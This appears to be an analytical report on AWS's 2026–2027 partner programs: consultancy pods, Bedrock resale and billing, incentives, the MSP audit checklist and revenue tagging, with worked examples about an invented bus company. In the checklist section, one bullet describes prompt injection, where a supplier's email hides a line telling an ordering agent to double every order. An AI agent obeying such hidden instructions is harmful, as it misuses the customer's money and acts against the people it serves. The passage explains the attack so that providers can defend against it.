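The bus company can illustrate this, again with invented numbers. Two engineers working there for 85 days put in about 960 hours. At $250 an hour, the partner would charge $240,000, and its own costs might be $180,000. AWS could do the job at the same cost and charge $120,000. It would lose $60,000 but recover that in a year if the agent's usage left AWS $5,000 a month after expenses. To match AWS's price, the partner would have to take the same loss, with no usage income to offset it.

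But AWS would also receive that $5,000 a month if a partner built the agent, so by undercutting a capable partner it would spend $60,000 to get income it would have had anyway. The discount makes sense for AWS when the project would otherwise fail, wait a year or go to Microsoft. It may also make sense at a few very large customers, where AWS wants the relationship and the lessons for its products. AWS has little reason to undercut its partners everywhere, though managers inside the unit may sometimes disagree because they have their own results to show.

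Fixed prices put pressure on partners even if AWS never offers a discount. Customers who have seen an offer with no hourly bill may ask consultancies for the same terms. A project that runs two months over is a small loss for AWS, but it could wipe out a year's profit at a consultancy with 40 employees.

Partners have worried about competition from AWS before. Fortune (2016) reported that AWS was planning a managed service for large customers, having earlier recruited and certified firms such as Accenture, Rackspace and Wipro to do that kind of work. In December 2016, an anonymous partner said of AWS in the article *Partners* (2016) that "they eat into your business as they grow". The worst fears have not come true in the decade since, and Accenture, for one, is still a leading AWS partner. But a large firm's survival is little evidence about smaller ones, which may have lost the work or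 left the market.

### What AWS and its partners reply

Brian Mitchell, a director of product and solutions at AWS, told Constellation Research that the unit complements partners and does not compete with them. Vasquez said that most customers already have partners and will want a pod that mixes their staff with AWS's. Taimur Rashid told Haranas that partners should first learn AWS's method, after which they and AWS can deliver projects together as they already do in other fields.

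Ruba Borno told Haranas in October that AWS is investing $1 billion "to do that ourselves" but is also sharing its approach, lessons and tools with partners. Borno wants partners to change how they work instead of keeping "the same old business model". Borno's best argument about competition with partners is that too few people can do this work.

Some arithmetic supports that argument. If AWS began with 300 engineers, they would form 50 to 60 pods. Working back to back on 45-day projects, those pods could finish at most about 480 a year. Even with several times as many engineers, AWS would need partners to meet most of the demand. TBR likewise expects suppliers to be selective about which customers get their engineers, and expects cooperation with partners to outweigh friction.

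A shortage guarantees partners some work, but AWS could still assign the 480 most valuable projects to its own pods and leave the rest to partners. That would not contradict any statement by Rashid or Borno.

*AWS’ Forward Deployed Engineers Is A ‘Force Multiplier For Partners’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Sepehr Noorizadeh, president of BizCloud Experts, a Premier partner in Texas, sees AWS's forward deployed engineers as a "force multiplier" for partners. In Noorizadeh's view, the engineers help a customer quickly test ideas and find one that works. Then "someone's going to have to go deploy it at scale", which is the partner's job. Noorizadeh also said that AWS brings partners into every customer conversation.

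This division of labor is sensible, but it differs from what AWS tells customers. AWS promises them finished systems in production, staff who can extend them, and agents that remain to help. If AWS keeps that promise, customers will need less outside help afterward. Despite its criticism, Tavant thinks plenty of work will remain, because someone has to govern and maintain an agent for years after the AWS pod leaves. Tavant may be right, since a company with two trained employees and one agent will probably need help by the time it has twenty agents. That later work may well bring in less revenue per engineer than the original project.

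Jay Modh of Intuitive.AI offers firmer evidence. He told Haranas in October that the firm was investing and selling jointly with AWS, and that it had deployed 42 FDEs in one month on large projects for Fortune 100 companies. That is enough FDEs for seven or eight pods. His account shows that AWS shares work with at least one partner, and at the kind of customer Tavant expects AWS to keep. Modh did not say who chose the projects, who set the prices or how much of its own money Intuitive.AI invested.

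All of these partners benefit from AWS's goodwill. Intuitive.AI sells jointly with the unit, and BizCloud plans to work with it. Noorizadeh spent four years at AWS before joining BizCloud in April 2026. Caylent, Slalom and Quantiphi, which Vasquez named as already taking part, had worked with the Innovation Center before. These firms have real experience with AWS, but they are also the most likely to have had a good one. Partners with complaints have good reason to keep them private while AWS decides who gets referrals, and the 2016 critic spoke only anonymously.

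The replies are convincing about how much work is available in 2026 but weak on how AWS divides it. AWS could resolve much of the doubt by publishing how much of the $1 billion goes to partners, how many projects partners lead, and when its own engineers must leave a project to the partner that found the customer. TBR similarly says that partners need to understand where their role begins and ends, especially if the supplier wants to keep control of its most important customers.

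### Which partners have most to lose

The overlap is greatest for large consultancies, because AWS is sending its pods to well-known companies and regulated industries. AWS also invited these consultancies first to lead projects, so they may lose some work and gain other work from the same program. For regional service providers, Vasquez had no clear route into the program in June, and many lack the Advanced tier that the competency requires. Most of their customers are too small to get an AWS pod, which shields them from competition with AWS for now, but they still face competition from Ode, which is going after mid-sized companies.

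Consultancies can advise customers more independently than AWS's engineers, who are unlikely to say that an agent would run better on Microsoft's cloud. TBR thinks this independence could get consultancies into projects early, when the customer is still choosing a model and a platform. It also considers them better placed to help with changes to jobs and approval processes. The FDE Competency does little to support this independence because it rewards partners for building on AWS. Customers may also reasonably wonder how neutral a firm is when AWS helps pay for its engineers.

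Some customers may decide that they need neither AWS nor a partner. Forrester reports that Uber sent 30 of its own engineers to work on two-week projects in its finance, legal and personnel departments. They ran 16 projects over two months, and the time needed for one kind of financial report fell from two days to ten minutes. Few companies have 30 such engineers to spare, but Forrester expects permanent in-house teams to take over this work eventually, which would shrink the market for both AWS's unit and its partners.

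## Terms for resellers and managed service providers

An agent may run for years after the deployment engineers leave. During that time, resellers can earn money by billing the customer for the AI model, and managed service providers (MSPs) can earn money by keeping the system working. AWS changed the terms for both groups at the start of 2026, and from January 1, 2027 it will also audit MSPs on how they handle agents.

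### How a reseller bills for Bedrock

Partners resell AWS through its Solution Provider Program. AWS refers interested firms to a distributor, a wholesaler that recruits and supports smaller resellers. Resellers and distributors could not offer Bedrock until October 14, 2025, according to AWS News' *Amazon Bedrock Now Available for Partner Resale* (2025).

Chen's *Amazon Bedrock Now Available for Partner Resale* lists eleven suppliers whose models partners could sell: AI21, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Luma AI, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Stability AI and TwelveLabs. OpenAI's leading models came to Bedrock only in 2026, so its entry in this October 2025 list can only have meant its open-weight models. It is unclear whether partners may resell those newer models. The AWS Marketplace page for *OpenAI Daybreak Red*, which gives access to the security model GPT-5.6 Cyber on Bedrock, lists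 OpenAI as the seller.

To resell Claude, a partner must also go through Anthropic's own approval process, according to Opti9, a Premier partner. Opti9 passed it and now advertises that customers cannot get Claude from an unapproved partner. A smaller reseller may be able to go through a distributor instead. Westcon-Comstor's *Bringing Anthropic’s Claude to the channel through AWS* announces an agreement with Anthropic that lets the distributor's partners offer Claude on Bedrock.

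The way resellers handle customers' AWS bills changed in November 2025. A company usually groups its AWS accounts into an organization, in which one management account receives the bill and controls security settings for the other accounts. Before the change, a reseller that wanted to handle the bill also had to control those settings, as AWS explained in a session at re:Invent 2025. Resellers had to persuade customers to accept this, and large resellers had to collect bills from hundreds of organizations every month. In *AWS Billing Transfer*, Holmbring (2026), who runs the AWS channel at the distributor SoftwareOne, compared the arrangement to giving away the house keys along with the alarm code.

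Billing Transfer lets a reseller take over a customer's AWS bill while the customer keeps control of its security settings. Suppose the invented bus company buys AWS services through a reseller. The reseller sends an invitation, and the bus company accepts it from its management account, which it keeps. AWS then invoices the reseller for the bus company's usage at the price the reseller pays. The bus company pays the reseller and gets no invoice from AWS. Its cost reports show either AWS's public prices or rates that the reseller has set. Billing Transfer is available to all resellers and distributors, except in AWS's US government and Chinese regions (AWS, 2025).

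Since April 2026, resellers have also been able to show customers the actual invoice amount, under a plan that AWS (2026) calls passthrough pricing. This suits a partner that charges a separate fee and wants to prove it adds no markup to AWS's price.

Resellers that buy through a distributor may have to wait for Billing Transfer. SoftwareOne tells customers that AWS is phasing out two older account models because of it, and that the version for these resellers is planned but not yet available. Pax8, a distributor that serves small providers, describes a setup in which Pax8, the partner and the customer each own separate accounts.

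### Where the margin comes from

AWS gives resellers a discount, and they keep whatever they don't pass on to the customer. The percentages are in program guides that only partners can read, so the numbers in this example are invented. If the bus company's agent uses $10,000 of Bedrock a month at public prices and the reseller's discount is 5%, AWS invoices the reseller for $9,500. The reseller keeps $500 if it charges the public price, or $200 if the bus company negotiates 3% off.

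The public price limits what a reseller can charge, because most customers could buy from AWS directly. *Beyond the Reseller* (Agrawal, 2025) cites survey figures from the research firm Techaisle showing that partners earn a 30% markup on cloud resale and a 70% margin on fully managed services. But a 30% markup on $9,500 would bring the bus company's bill to $12,350, and it has no reason to pay that for the same service. The 30% figure probably includes support or other products that partners bundle with the cloud. Managed services still look far more profitable. At a 70% margin, a $3,000 monthly fee for running the agent would leave the partner $2,100, about four times what it makes on the resale.

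Resellers have also lost a source of margin. AWS charges less when a customer commits to a level of usage in advance, and some partners used to buy these commitments and move the discounts between customers. AWS stopped this on June 1, 2025. A partner can still buy a commitment for a customer, but it has to be in the customer's name and appear on the customer's bill, Spencer Pingry of the cost management firm Cloud Capital told CIO Dive.

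Billing Transfer makes resellers financially responsible for their customers' usage, so they bear the risk of an unexpectedly large bill. An agent stuck in a loop can use many tokens in a weekend. If the bus company refused to pay a resulting $40,000 bill, the reseller could still owe AWS $38,000, which is more than six years of its $500 monthly margin. A firm that resells Bedrock needs spending alerts and a contract that specifies who pays for such accidents.

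### The 2026 resale incentives

AWS merged or replaced most of its resale incentives on January 1, 2026. Vora's *Updates to AWS Channel Partner Programs to Drive Growth in 2026* lists the changes, and Julia Chen explained how they work in CRN's *AWS Partners ‘Are The Lifeblood,’ Says CEO Garman* (2025).

| Incentive | What AWS pays for | What it replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Base Benefit | Reselling AWS services | The Base incentive and the Technical Capability Discount |
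| New Customer Incentive | Winning customers that are new to AWS | The Partner Originated Discount, the Public Sector Discount and the "Grow" part of the Customer Engagement Incentive |
| Partner Growth Incentive | Growth of the partner's whole AWS resale business | Payments for growth in single accounts or part of the business |
| Private Pricing Resell incentives | Sales in which the customer commits to spending in return for better prices | Discounts only; AWS now adds cash |

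Agrawal writes that partners had often treated the old stackable discounts as a pleasant surprise, not as income they could plan on. The growth incentive is easier to predict because AWS looks at one total and pays in cash every quarter, according to ChannelE2E's *Updated AWS Channel Partner Program Boosts Incentives, Benefits for Partners*. But a single total can also hurt a small reseller. If ten of its customers each spend $2,000 more a month and one that spent $30,000 a month leaves, its total falls by $10,000 a month despite the growth from the other ten.

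AWS has not published the size of any of these payments, but an older scheme, the Customer Engagement Incentive, gives some sense of scale. Under that scheme, a partner could earn $1,000 for scoping a new customer's project worth $5,000 to $250,000 a year, according to TD SYNNEX's *AWS Customer Engagement Incentive Flyer* (2024). That payment was for the first of the scheme's three phases, and the New Customer Incentive replaced only the third.

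The private pricing terms matter most for large sales. Chen told CRN that partners earn more than before on deals below a "large multimillion-dollar threshold". Above it, AWS may sign the customer directly but now pays the partner for its part in the sale. AWS has not published the threshold. The changes exclude some regions and government customers.

Partners can also register these deals. Chen said partners had long complained about working with a customer for months, only for a rival to offer a lower price. AWS now records which partner reached the customer first and pays it a higher incentive, even if another firm closes the sale. The customer can still choose the cheaper offer, but the rival earns less from AWS and has less room to cut its price, so customers may pay for some of this protection.

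Partners welcomed the changes. Jason Salzetti, who heads Deloitte Consulting, told CRN that they were "music to our ears", mainly because simpler pricing is easier to explain to the firm's many account leaders. Justin Copie, chief executive of Innovative Solutions, said that deal registration made his company more confident about pursuing larger and more complex deals (Channel Insider, *AWS Partner Reacts to Program Changes & Channel Commitment*, 2025). Innovative Solutions serves small businesses and startups, but it is also one of fewer than 30 partners worldwide with a strategic collaboration agreement with AWS, so a reseller without that access might be less enthusiastic.

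### New customers and the Greenfield program

AWS calls a company that is new to its cloud a greenfield customer. In AWS's *Partner Greenfield Program*, a partner sets up a dedicated practice to find such customers, and AWS invests alongside the partner over several years. The priority areas are migration and modernization, generative AI, and security.

According to Agrawal, AWS pays for staff and marketing at partners that accept specific targets for new customers. Unlike a discount, which pays a reseller only after it has won a customer, money for staff pays for a salesperson during the months when nobody buys. In Techaisle's survey, 59% of partners get 70% of their new revenue from existing customers, which may be why AWS thinks this support is necessary. If a partner misses its target and AWS stops paying, the partner may still have the salesperson on its payroll.

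### What changes for resellers in 2027

AWS has not publicly announced any new resale incentives for 2027. It may still do so, since its deadline for giving partners the detailed 2026 guides was the end of December 2025. The main change it has announced is that, from January 1, funding benefits depend on attributed revenue, the customer spending that AWS measures and credits to a partner, as Chen told ChannelBuzz.ca. The 2026 rates may therefore not last through 2027, especially as AWS also plans to simplify its funding rules during the year.

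### OpenAI's credits

OpenAI, like AWS and its partners, is paying to increase the use of Bedrock. Its re:Invent offer of $50,000 in AWS credits per eligible customer, $25 million in all, supports two levels of access to its models for security work. Haranas reports that Daybreak Red gives customers GPT-6 Cyber, and Daybreak Blue gives them the more general models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

Both Daybreak levels, Blue and Red, had been on Bedrock since August with older models. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) describes Blue as general-purpose models with safeguards adapted to authorized defensive work and Red as models trained specifically for security. Amazon said AWS's security teams were already using both to find and fix flaws.

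If OpenAI earns a share of what customers spend on its models through Bedrock, it gets back part of what the credits cost it. The credits also remove a common obstacle to trying a new model, which is the lack of a budget for it. A hospital's security team, for example, may want to start in March but have no money until the next financial year. Once it has connected the model to its code and used up the $50,000, it is more likely to find the money to continue.

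Resellers have less to gain at first. A reseller that earns a percentage of what the customer pays may earn little or nothing on usage covered by credits. A partner that can fix the flaws the model finds has more to gain, since the hospital may have saved enough on the model to pay for that work.

Anthropic decides which resellers may offer Claude on AWS, and OpenAI gives customers a reason to start using its models there. A partner that sells Bedrock now has to follow the model makers' terms as well as AWS's.

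### A managed services program built around agents

AWS says it validates managed service providers through an outside audit of their technical skills and business health. Just over 295 firms have passed, about 0.2% of AWS's partners, according to *The Only Agent in the Room* (Fabrix.ai, 2026).

AWS now describes the program as "agentic-first". The program sorts providers into five stages of maturity, and AWS promises that they will earn more as they make more use of agents in their own operations and their customers' systems. In June 2026, AWS added a package for these providers that includes trials of its agents for security, software operations and cost control, according to ChannelE2E's *AWS builds new partner strategy around agentic AI outcomes*.

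AWS justifies the investment with figures on how well MSPs' customers do, but the figures don't agree. In late 2025 Chen said validated MSPs had retention rates eight times higher than traditional resellers (CRN, *AWS Boosts MSP Partner Incentives*). A few months later Chen gave 58% better retention and 29% longer engagements (CRN, *8 Huge New AWS Partner Programs, Incentives And AI Tech*, 2026), but the program's web page gives 29% as the improvement in retention. The comparison groups may differ, or someone may have mixed up two numbers. Even a correct figure would not show how much the MSP contributed, because companies that hire one tend to have larger and more permanent systems to begin with.

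### Version 8.0 of the checklist

The auditors use a validation checklist. AWS began piloting version 8.0 on August 21, 2026, and it replaces version 7.1 on January 1. Chen told ChannelBuzz.ca that the checklist is more than 30 pages long and covers business, people, governance, platform, security and operations, with some items mandatory and others recommended. Version 8.0 adds 24 controls and changes 27 existing ones, according to *What are AWS Managed Services?* (Palmer, 2026). Palmer works for DoiT, an MSP that also sells software for preparing for the audit.

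Palmer gives more detail in *DoiT Equips Existing and Aspiring MSPs* (2026). Four of the requirements, taken from the two articles, show what an MSP would have to do for the bus company:

- **Cost per agent.** The provider must be able to show how many tokens each agent uses and what its model calls cost. If the bus company has one agent that orders parts and another that answers drivers' questions, a single monthly total for Bedrock is not enough.
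- **Cost optimization.** The provider must work on reducing the cost of AI systems. It might move the drivers' questions to a cheaper model and keep the expensive one for orders.
- **Business results for each customer.** The provider must show measurable results from AI. For the bus company, this could be the number of working days lost to missing parts before and after the agent arrived.
- **Protection against prompt injection.** In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A supplier's email could contain a line telling the ordering agent to double every order, for example. The new controls cover ways of preventing this.

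The new version also covers zero trust for agents, which means checking each request an agent makes, even from inside the company's network. Palmer also lists forward deployed engineers among the newly required roles, so a provider may need people with skills like those in the Forward Deployed Engineering Competency even if it never applies for it.

DoiT says most providers cannot meet the AI controls with their current tools. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the first requirement makes the claim plausible. An ordinary cloud bill shows how much a customer spent on a model, but not which agent incurred the cost, unless someone labeled the usage beforehand.

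The new version of the checklist will apply to providers with an audit or renewal in 2027. Chen advised small providers to print it, mark what they can and cannot do today, and ask AWS about the rest.

### Cash for managed services

Until 2026, the program gave validated MSPs a badge and some marketing money. *New benefits for AWS Managed Services Partners* (Reed, 2025) announced three benefits starting January 1, 2026, one each for helping customers adopt and use the cloud, working with strategic services such as generative AI and security, and serving government customers. Chen told CRN that AWS would pay these as "monetary incentives".

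AWS pays cash to a managed service provider (MSP) that submits proof it manages a customer's systems. In March 2026, AWS added another payment for growth in the accounts the MSP manages. Agrawal reports that AWS bases the MSP incentive on the revenue a provider manages, regardless of who sold the customer its AWS services. A small provider can therefore earn the incentive on a customer that buys directly from AWS or from a larger reseller.

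The growth payment can conflict with the new checklist. AWS will require providers to reduce the cost of customers' AI systems, but it pays them extra when those customers' accounts grow. An MSP that cuts the bus company's token bill by 30% satisfies the auditor but may lose part of its payment. It could recover that if the bus company spends the savings on another agent, which is presumably what AWS hopes for.

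Chen told ChannelBuzz.ca that AWS intends to pay agentic providers more in 2027. AWS has not published the rates or said how much a provider must use agents to qualify.

### Whether small providers gain most

Chen also argued that agents help smaller MSPs most because agents let them take on more customers without hiring. This is plausible because a provider needs four or five engineers to keep one on duty for all 168 hours of the week, whether it has 20 customers or 200. For a firm with 12 employees, that is over a third of the staff. If an agent could handle routine alarms at night and wake an engineer only for serious ones, the firm could use most of those people for other work. A firm with 1,200 employees would save more in total but a much smaller share of its costs.

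However, the audit also costs small firms proportionally more. If each of the 24 new controls takes 30 hours and each of the 27 changed ones takes 10, the total would be 990 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. At $70 an hour, that would cost about $69,000. It would use about 4% of the 12-person firm's working time, compared with 0.04% of the large firm's. Some of the work, such as documenting results for each customer, does grow with the number of customers, so a small provider has less of it to do.

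These hours are guesses, but other firms already sell help with the preparation. On AWS Marketplace, Assure Prime offers help with finding gaps, fixing them, assembling evidence and rehearsing the audit. AWS covers part of the expense. Fabrix.ai, whose software is on a list of ten products recommended to MSPs, says that validated providers can get up to $50,000 a year from AWS for tools and marketing. That money would not pay for staff time, and first-time applicants are not yet validated.

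On these numbers, the small firm would still save money overall if agents let it do without one engineer at $120,000 a year. But it could make that saving without the badge, because agents can watch a customer's systems at night whether or not an auditor has checked the provider. Chen's argument therefore supports using agents more strongly than it supports joining the program. A small provider has to weigh the cost of the audit against what the badge brings, mainly cash from AWS, referrals and customers' trust.

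AWS has offered little evidence specific to small firms. The program's web page features Innova Solutions, which reports cost reductions of 15% to 25%, but for enterprise customers. AWS also says onboarding now takes under an hour instead of weeks, which would help providers of any size. The eligible MSPs that Fabrix.ai names are NTT Data, Capgemini, IBM, Wipro and Telefónica, all very large.

The smaller partners quoted in public are positive. Joshua Corb, founder of the Advanced partner Basis, told CRN in late 2025 that AWS pays incentives, helps clients and joins the firm's calls with them. Aaron Rees, chief executive of the consultancy Rebura, says in a testimonial for AWS that the program "keeps challenging us to raise the bar". Rebura belongs to the distributor Westcon-Comstor, so it has more support than an independent firm of its size. Corb spoke more than eight months before the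 version 8.0 pilot, and neither he nor Rees addresses the cost of the new controls.

Analysts have also been favorable. ChannelE2E's *AWS Partner Updates Put MSP Revenue, AI Services in Focus* quotes Rob Enderle of Enderle Group on a separate AWS program that gives sales leads to small partners serving the public sector. He called it "a massive advantage" for firms with little marketing budget. In June, however, ChannelE2E raised the concern that small MSPs may not have the time and paperwork needed to prove results. Chen replied that asking for proof without providing resources "would be setting them up to fail". Chen was discussing a different program, for business results, but the same standard can be applied to the checklist.

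A small MSP whose validation is due for renewal in 2027 has to start work on the new controls now if it wants to keep its cash payments. An MSP that has never held the badge can wait until AWS publishes the 2027 rates, and use agents in the meantime.

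## Paying partners by measured AWS revenue

AWS plans to apply whatever rates it sets for 2027 to attributed revenue, which it calculates with AWS Revenue Measurement. AWS (2026) introduced the system in January as Partner Revenue Measurement, and many partner guides still use the abbreviation PRM.

Until then, AWS judged a partner's contribution mainly by the deals it had registered. Julia Chen told CRN that AWS could see which deals a partner brought in or joined, but sometimes could not trace them "all the way to revenue". Wyra, a vendor that writes about the system for partners, points out that a partner that closed a large deal could therefore look better than one whose customers used more of AWS every year. AWS now adds up what customers spend on items that carry a partner's identifier. Chen described the result as "tagged and not estimated". A partner can get credit even if an AWS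 salesperson booked the deal.

### How AWS recognizes a partner's work

The mark contains a product code, which a partner gets by listing a product on AWS Marketplace. A consultancy with no software can list its professional services instead. Clazar's *AWS PRM Resource Tagging Guide* (2026) explains that a free listing is enough and that the customer does not have to buy anything through Marketplace. The partner then has three main ways to use the code.

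**Resource tags.** A resource is something a customer rents from AWS, such as a server or a database, and a tag is a label on it. At the invented bus company, the partner would first ask permission to tag resources in the company's account. The partner's engineers would then give each server and database they set up a tag named `aws-apn-id`, with the product code as its value. AWS credits the partner with the cost of each tagged resource until someone shuts the resource down or removes the tag, which the bus company can do at any time.

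More than 70 AWS services support these tags, according to Cloudsoft's *Partner Revenue Measurement (PRM) Implementation Service*. Clazar advises engineers to put the tag in the templates they use to create resources, so that new resources carry it automatically. Older templates may still lack the tag. In *AWS Partner Revenue Measurement*, Sharma (2026) describes a developer who rebuilds a resource from such a template. The system keeps running and the customer keeps paying, but the partner stops getting credit, without warning.

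**User agent strings.** When a program sends AWS a request, such as to start a server, it includes a short text called the user agent string, which identifies the program. A partner can add its product code to this string. Engineers can write the code into the program or put it in a setting that the program reads when it starts, as AWS (2026) explained when it added this method in April. They then check CloudTrail, AWS's log of such requests, to confirm that the code appears. AWS credits the partner with spending on the resources involved in the program's requests.

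According to AWS's *Manual Implementation*, the credit lapses unless the program makes at least one request per resource per month, though a request that only reads the resource's status is enough. The method also doesn't work for resources that engineers create with CloudFormation, AWS's template tool, because CloudFormation sends the requests under its own name. AWS recommends tags in that case. On August 31, AWS extended the method to more services, and partners already using it got the wider coverage without further work.

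**Marketplace metering** takes no work from partners because AWS automatically counts the customer's use of EC2 (rented servers) and SageMaker AI (tools for building and running models). It covers only machine learning products and machine images (ready-made copies of a server with software installed) that customers buy on Marketplace, so a consultancy that builds custom agents would gain little from it.

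In November, AWS added two more methods, according to AiSeek's *AWS Revenue Measurement adds identity and SaaS account tagging* (2026). With identity tagging, a partner tags the user or role that its software uses in AWS, so it doesn't have to tag each resource or change any code. With account tagging, a company that sells software over the internet tags a whole AWS account and gets credit for all eligible spending in it. The account must host only one product.

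### Tagging Bedrock models and agents

The partner cannot tag the Bedrock models directly because they are not resources in the bus company's account. The partner's engineers have to create an application inference profile, an entry in that account that points to one model. They tag the profile and have the agent call it instead of the model.

AWS describes these profiles to customers who want to divide up their own AI costs, but it gave partners nearly the same steps for tagging Bedrock usage under its older migration funding program. The new partner tag presumably works this way too, since Polarity, which sells tagging help on AWS Marketplace, lists Bedrock among the services that resource tags cover.

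Each profile points to a single model. If the bus company's agent uses one model for orders and a cheaper one for drivers' questions, the engineers need two profiles, and another whenever they switch to a new model. Profiles also don't work with some kinds of request, including the Responses and Chat Completions formats. For those, AWS tells customers to group their usage with a feature called Projects.

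Besides a model, an agent uses a database and storage, which the partner can tag in the ordinary way. It is less clear how AWS credits the agent's use of AgentCore. Identity tagging might help if AWS counts AgentCore as eligible spending, because an agent works under a role. No method can capture usage outside AWS, so the partner earns no credit for calls the agent makes directly to OpenAI or for an open model it runs on the bus company's own machines.

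Partners that hold the AI Competency had the earliest tagging deadline. Sharma reports that AWS asked them to tag at least one AI service by May 31, 2026. He thinks tags are most often lost on AI systems, where usage is growing fastest and engineers are least careful about tagging.

### The monthly figures

Since April 23, a dashboard in Partner Central has shown partners their monthly attributed revenue, broken down by their products and by AWS service, according to AWS (2026).

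On July 29, AWS updated its guide to say that the figures arrive 17 days after the end of the month instead of 45. If a tag went missing on August 3, a partner would now see the drop in the figures around September 17 instead of October 15. A separate table on the dashboard shows whether each method is measuring anything for a product, so a partner can catch some faults sooner.

Clazar says the dashboard shows only figures combined across customers, and only when a product has enough customers to protect their privacy. A partner that sees its revenue fall by $40,000 may therefore have to check several customers' accounts to find the missing tags. A partner with very few customers might not see a figure at all.

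AWS pays many incentives on particular deals, though, so it also needs to know which deal the revenue came from. AWS's *Revenue Attribution ID* describes an identifier that links a product to its deals. Each month, the partner enters the percentage of the product's AWS usage that belongs to each deal. AWS requires these percentages from software companies whose customers share servers. It does not show partners the resulting revenue for each deal.

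Wyra (2026) objects that this brings back some of the guesswork the system was meant to remove, because the split is "a number the partner types in". Chen's description of the revenue as "tagged and not estimated" fits a product's total revenue better than the share from one deal. Wyra also expects AWS to approve some payments automatically once a deal reaches a revenue target. That would save partners paperwork, but a partner that just missed the target might have nobody to explain its case to.

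### When payments depend on it

The sources give several dates. Besides Clazar and Sharma, the sources include *AWS Partner Revenue Measurement (PRM)*, a Marketplace listing from PartnerCloud, which sets up the system for other partners.

| Date | What depends on the measurement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 31, 2026 | AI Competency holders need one tagged AI service | Sharma |
| July 31, 2026 | Partners need the system in place to request new funding | PartnerCloud; Clazar |
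| End of 2026 | All AWS partner programs rely on it | Chen, to CRN earlier in 2026 |
| January 1, 2027 | AWS bases funding benefits on attributed revenue | ChannelBuzz.ca |
| During 2027 | Programs start paying incentives on it "one by one" | Chen, to Haranas in December 2026 |

The July deadline only required partners to have set up the system. According to PartnerCloud, that meant having at least one product measured in an environment that real customers used. From January, the amount of revenue also matters.

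The last two dates may both be right. AWS could start using attributed revenue on January 1 to decide who gets funding, and then change each program's payment formula over the year. Chen said earlier that all programs would rely on the measurement by the end of 2026, which is harder to reconcile with a switch "one by one" in 2027. AWS has probably moved more slowly than it planned. It has not published a timetable for individual programs, so partners cannot yet tell when each of their payments will change.

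Waiting could still cost a partner money, because attribution begins only when the tag is in place. Partners with existing funding agreements must also keep using the tags those agreements require. Wyra says the Migration Acceleration Program, which has its own tag, will switch to the new one in 2027.

At the same time, AWS is reducing its funding vehicles to about 14 deliverables and outcomes, according to Chen, who told ChannelBuzz.ca that small partners had found the existing framework hard to navigate. A deliverable is something the partner hands over, which might be a written assessment or a finished migration. An outcome is what the customer gets from the work, and AWS has separate funding tied to business results. AWS will introduce more consistent rules during 2027.

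A small firm without a funding specialist could save a lot of time if it could look up its planned work and find one set of rules. But AWS has not published the list of 14 or the amounts, so partners don't yet know whether the change removes paperwork or mainly sorts the old programs under new headings.

### An invented example

Suppose the bus company spends $100,000 a month on AWS, all of it on systems that one partner built. The partner has tagged servers and databases that cost $60,000. The other $40,000 is untagged. Of this, $10,000 is for an agent that calls its model without a profile, and $30,000 is for systems that a developer rebuilt from an old template.

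If the incentive were 5%, AWS would pay the partner $3,000 a month on $60,000 of measured revenue. With full tagging, it would pay $5,000. The partner would lose $2,000 a month, or $24,000 a year, even though it did the same work for the customer.

If an engineer needed 40 hours at $100 an hour to fix the tags, the partner would recover the $4,000 in two months. For a customer that spends only $2,000 a month, the same gap would cost the partner $40 a month, and recovering the $4,000 would take more than eight years. Firms with many small customers can't afford to fix tags by hand in each account, so they need templates that add the tag from the start.

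### What the rule favors

Measured revenue suits software companies best, because their products use AWS services for as long as customers run them. Dack Busch of Qumulo, a data storage software company, called the tag "so easy to implement" and said he had wanted something like it for several years (Bilovsky, Bornholdt and Xu, *Unlock revenue insights in the new Attributed Revenue Dashboard*). Trend Micro (2026) added support for the tags to its cloud security product in May.

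Busch took part in AWS's pilot, and AWS chose the quotation. Other partners have found the work harder. Sharma, who writes for the consultancy Applify, calls the system "dependency-heavy" because a partner has to link accounts, get a listing approved and turn on a cost tool before it can tag anything. PartnerCloud offers to do the setup in seven days, with AWS paying the full cost for eligible partners. That funding suggests some partners find the tag harder to use than Qumulo did.

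#### Advice

A consultant who spends three months helping the bus company decide which agents to build creates no AWS resources to tag, and so gets no attributed revenue if another firm builds them. A security specialist who spends weeks correcting an agent's permissions could also get none. AWS's *Troubleshooting Partner Revenue Measurement* explains that tags on IAM, the service that controls who may do what in an AWS account, earn no credit because IAM is free.

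By contrast, a monitoring program that reads a server's status once a month could keep its credit for that server. A partner gets credit only where a customer uses AWS, so Wyra thinks there is little point in gaming the tags. But the customer's spending does not prove that the partner caused it.

AWS also pays for some advice through a fund for structured AI assessments, introduced in 2026. Chen told CRN the fund was meant to share the risk that partners take at the start of a project. Partners still register their deals with AWS, so it has a record of who was involved. Neither the fund nor deal registration gives the consultant a share of the revenue if the bus company's agents run for five years.

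#### Lower bills

Suppose the partner has tagged everything and then switches off idle servers and moves simple questions to a cheaper model, cutting the bus company's bill by 20%. The bus company saves $20,000 a month, but the partner's attributed revenue falls to $80,000 and its incentive falls from $5,000 to $4,000.

The partner would lose $1,000 a month by saving its customer money. The conflict is worse for managed service providers, because their new checklist requires such savings. A contract can solve the problem. If the bus company paid the partner 10% of the savings, the partner would receive $2,000, more than it lost, and the bus company would still keep $18,000. But a partner that charges nothing for such advice has a reason not to mention the idle servers.

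Customers have some protection because they can use the tags to see what each partner's systems cost, which AWS promotes as a benefit. But the bus company can't tell from a high cost alone whether a system could run for less, and it may need an independent engineer to find out.

AWS has not publicly addressed this conflict. It said it raised incentives for managed service providers partly because their customers use three times as much of AWS as traditional resellers' customers do, CRN reported. That is a reason to reward growth, but it gives little indication of how much of that usage is waste. The best counterexample is DoiT, which built its business on controlling cloud costs and still drives billions of dollars in AWS sales (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Star DoiT On Buying Startups, AI ‘Tokenomics’ Shift*). A partner can evidently cut bills and do well with AWS, though DoiT's size may explain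 much of that. A firm with ten customers would be hurt much more by losing one large bill.

#### Two partners, one system

A resource can carry only one partner's tag. Suppose the consultancy that built the bus company's agent leaves on day 85, and a managed service provider takes over the daily work. Both can reasonably claim credit for the spending. AWS tells partners in this position to agree with each other and the customer on who owns the tag before anyone changes it. According to Clazar, the new partner may replace the old tag only if the customer approves.

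AWS prefers user agent strings for partners who share a resource, because each partner can put its own code in its own requests. The consultancy could build its code into the agent, which would keep making requests after the engineers left. The provider could put its code in its monitoring software. The method fails if both codes end up in the same string, which can happen when two partners use the same setup in Terraform, another common template tool.

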